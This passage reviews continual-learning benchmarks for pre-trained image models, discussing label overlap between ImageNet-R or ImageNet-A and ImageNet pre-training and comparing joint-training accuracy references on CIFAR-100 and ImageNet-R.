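All 200 of ImageNet-R's labels come from ImageNet, but *DualPrompt* (2022) proposed it as a relatively fair test for pre-trained models because its images show the classes in styles such as cartoons, graffiti and origami. The backbone may have learned from thousands of photographs of goldfish, but it still has to recognize a goldfish in a drawing. The benchmark therefore tests adaptation to new styles more than the learning of unfamiliar classes.

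*From Offline to Online Memory-Free and Task-Free Continual Learning via Fine-Grained Hypergradients* (2025) calls it unfair to test on ImageNet after pre-training on ImageNet-21K, but still uses ImageNet-R and CIFAR-100. *Enhancing Plasticity for First Session Adaptation Continual Learning* says that the four benchmarks proposed to replace ImageNet do not overlap with it. One of the four is ImageNet-A, where this can be true only of the images, because its 200 classes are also ImageNet classes.

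The overlap helps methods that leave the features mostly unchanged, even though all the methods in a comparison usually share a backbone. If the backbone already separates the classes, a frozen adapter starts strong and later training has less to improve. Repeating the comparison between frozen, separate and shared adapters on the backbone trained on 611 classes would test how much the overlap matters.

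### The accuracy of joint training

Joint training teaches a model all the classes at once, so comparing a method with it gives an estimate of how much accuracy the method loses by learning in stages. Three sets of percentage accuracies from the earlier sections can serve as references.

| Reference | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network trained on all classes (McDonnell and colleagues) | 93.8 | 86.6 |
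| Joint training in the SLDC comparison (Rao, Xu and colleagues) | 93.56 | 82.74 |
| Adapter trained in stages, classifier trained on all images (Tan, Zhou and colleagues) | 92.57 | 82.02 |

The two joint-training results agree fairly well on CIFAR-100 but differ by almost four points on ImageNet-R, so neither is a fixed upper limit there. RSIAT, which learns in stages, reached 82.69% on ImageNet-R, almost the same as the lower joint-training result. For some of their tests, McDonnell and colleagues used a backbone further trained on the standard ImageNet dataset. If they used it for joint training on ImageNet-R, the overlap in labels between the two datasets may have helped them reach the higher result, 86.6%.

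The adapter that Dopico-Castro and colleagues froze after the first task is only 3.6 points below the best reference on CIFAR-100 and 7.3 below it on ImageNet-R. Training on later tasks can therefore add roughly those amounts at most, whether a method uses one adapter or many.

Stanford Cars separates methods more clearly than CIFAR-100 does. The versions of SLDC that Rao, Xu and colleagues tested differed by up to 34 points on Stanford Cars, but by only eight on CIFAR-100.
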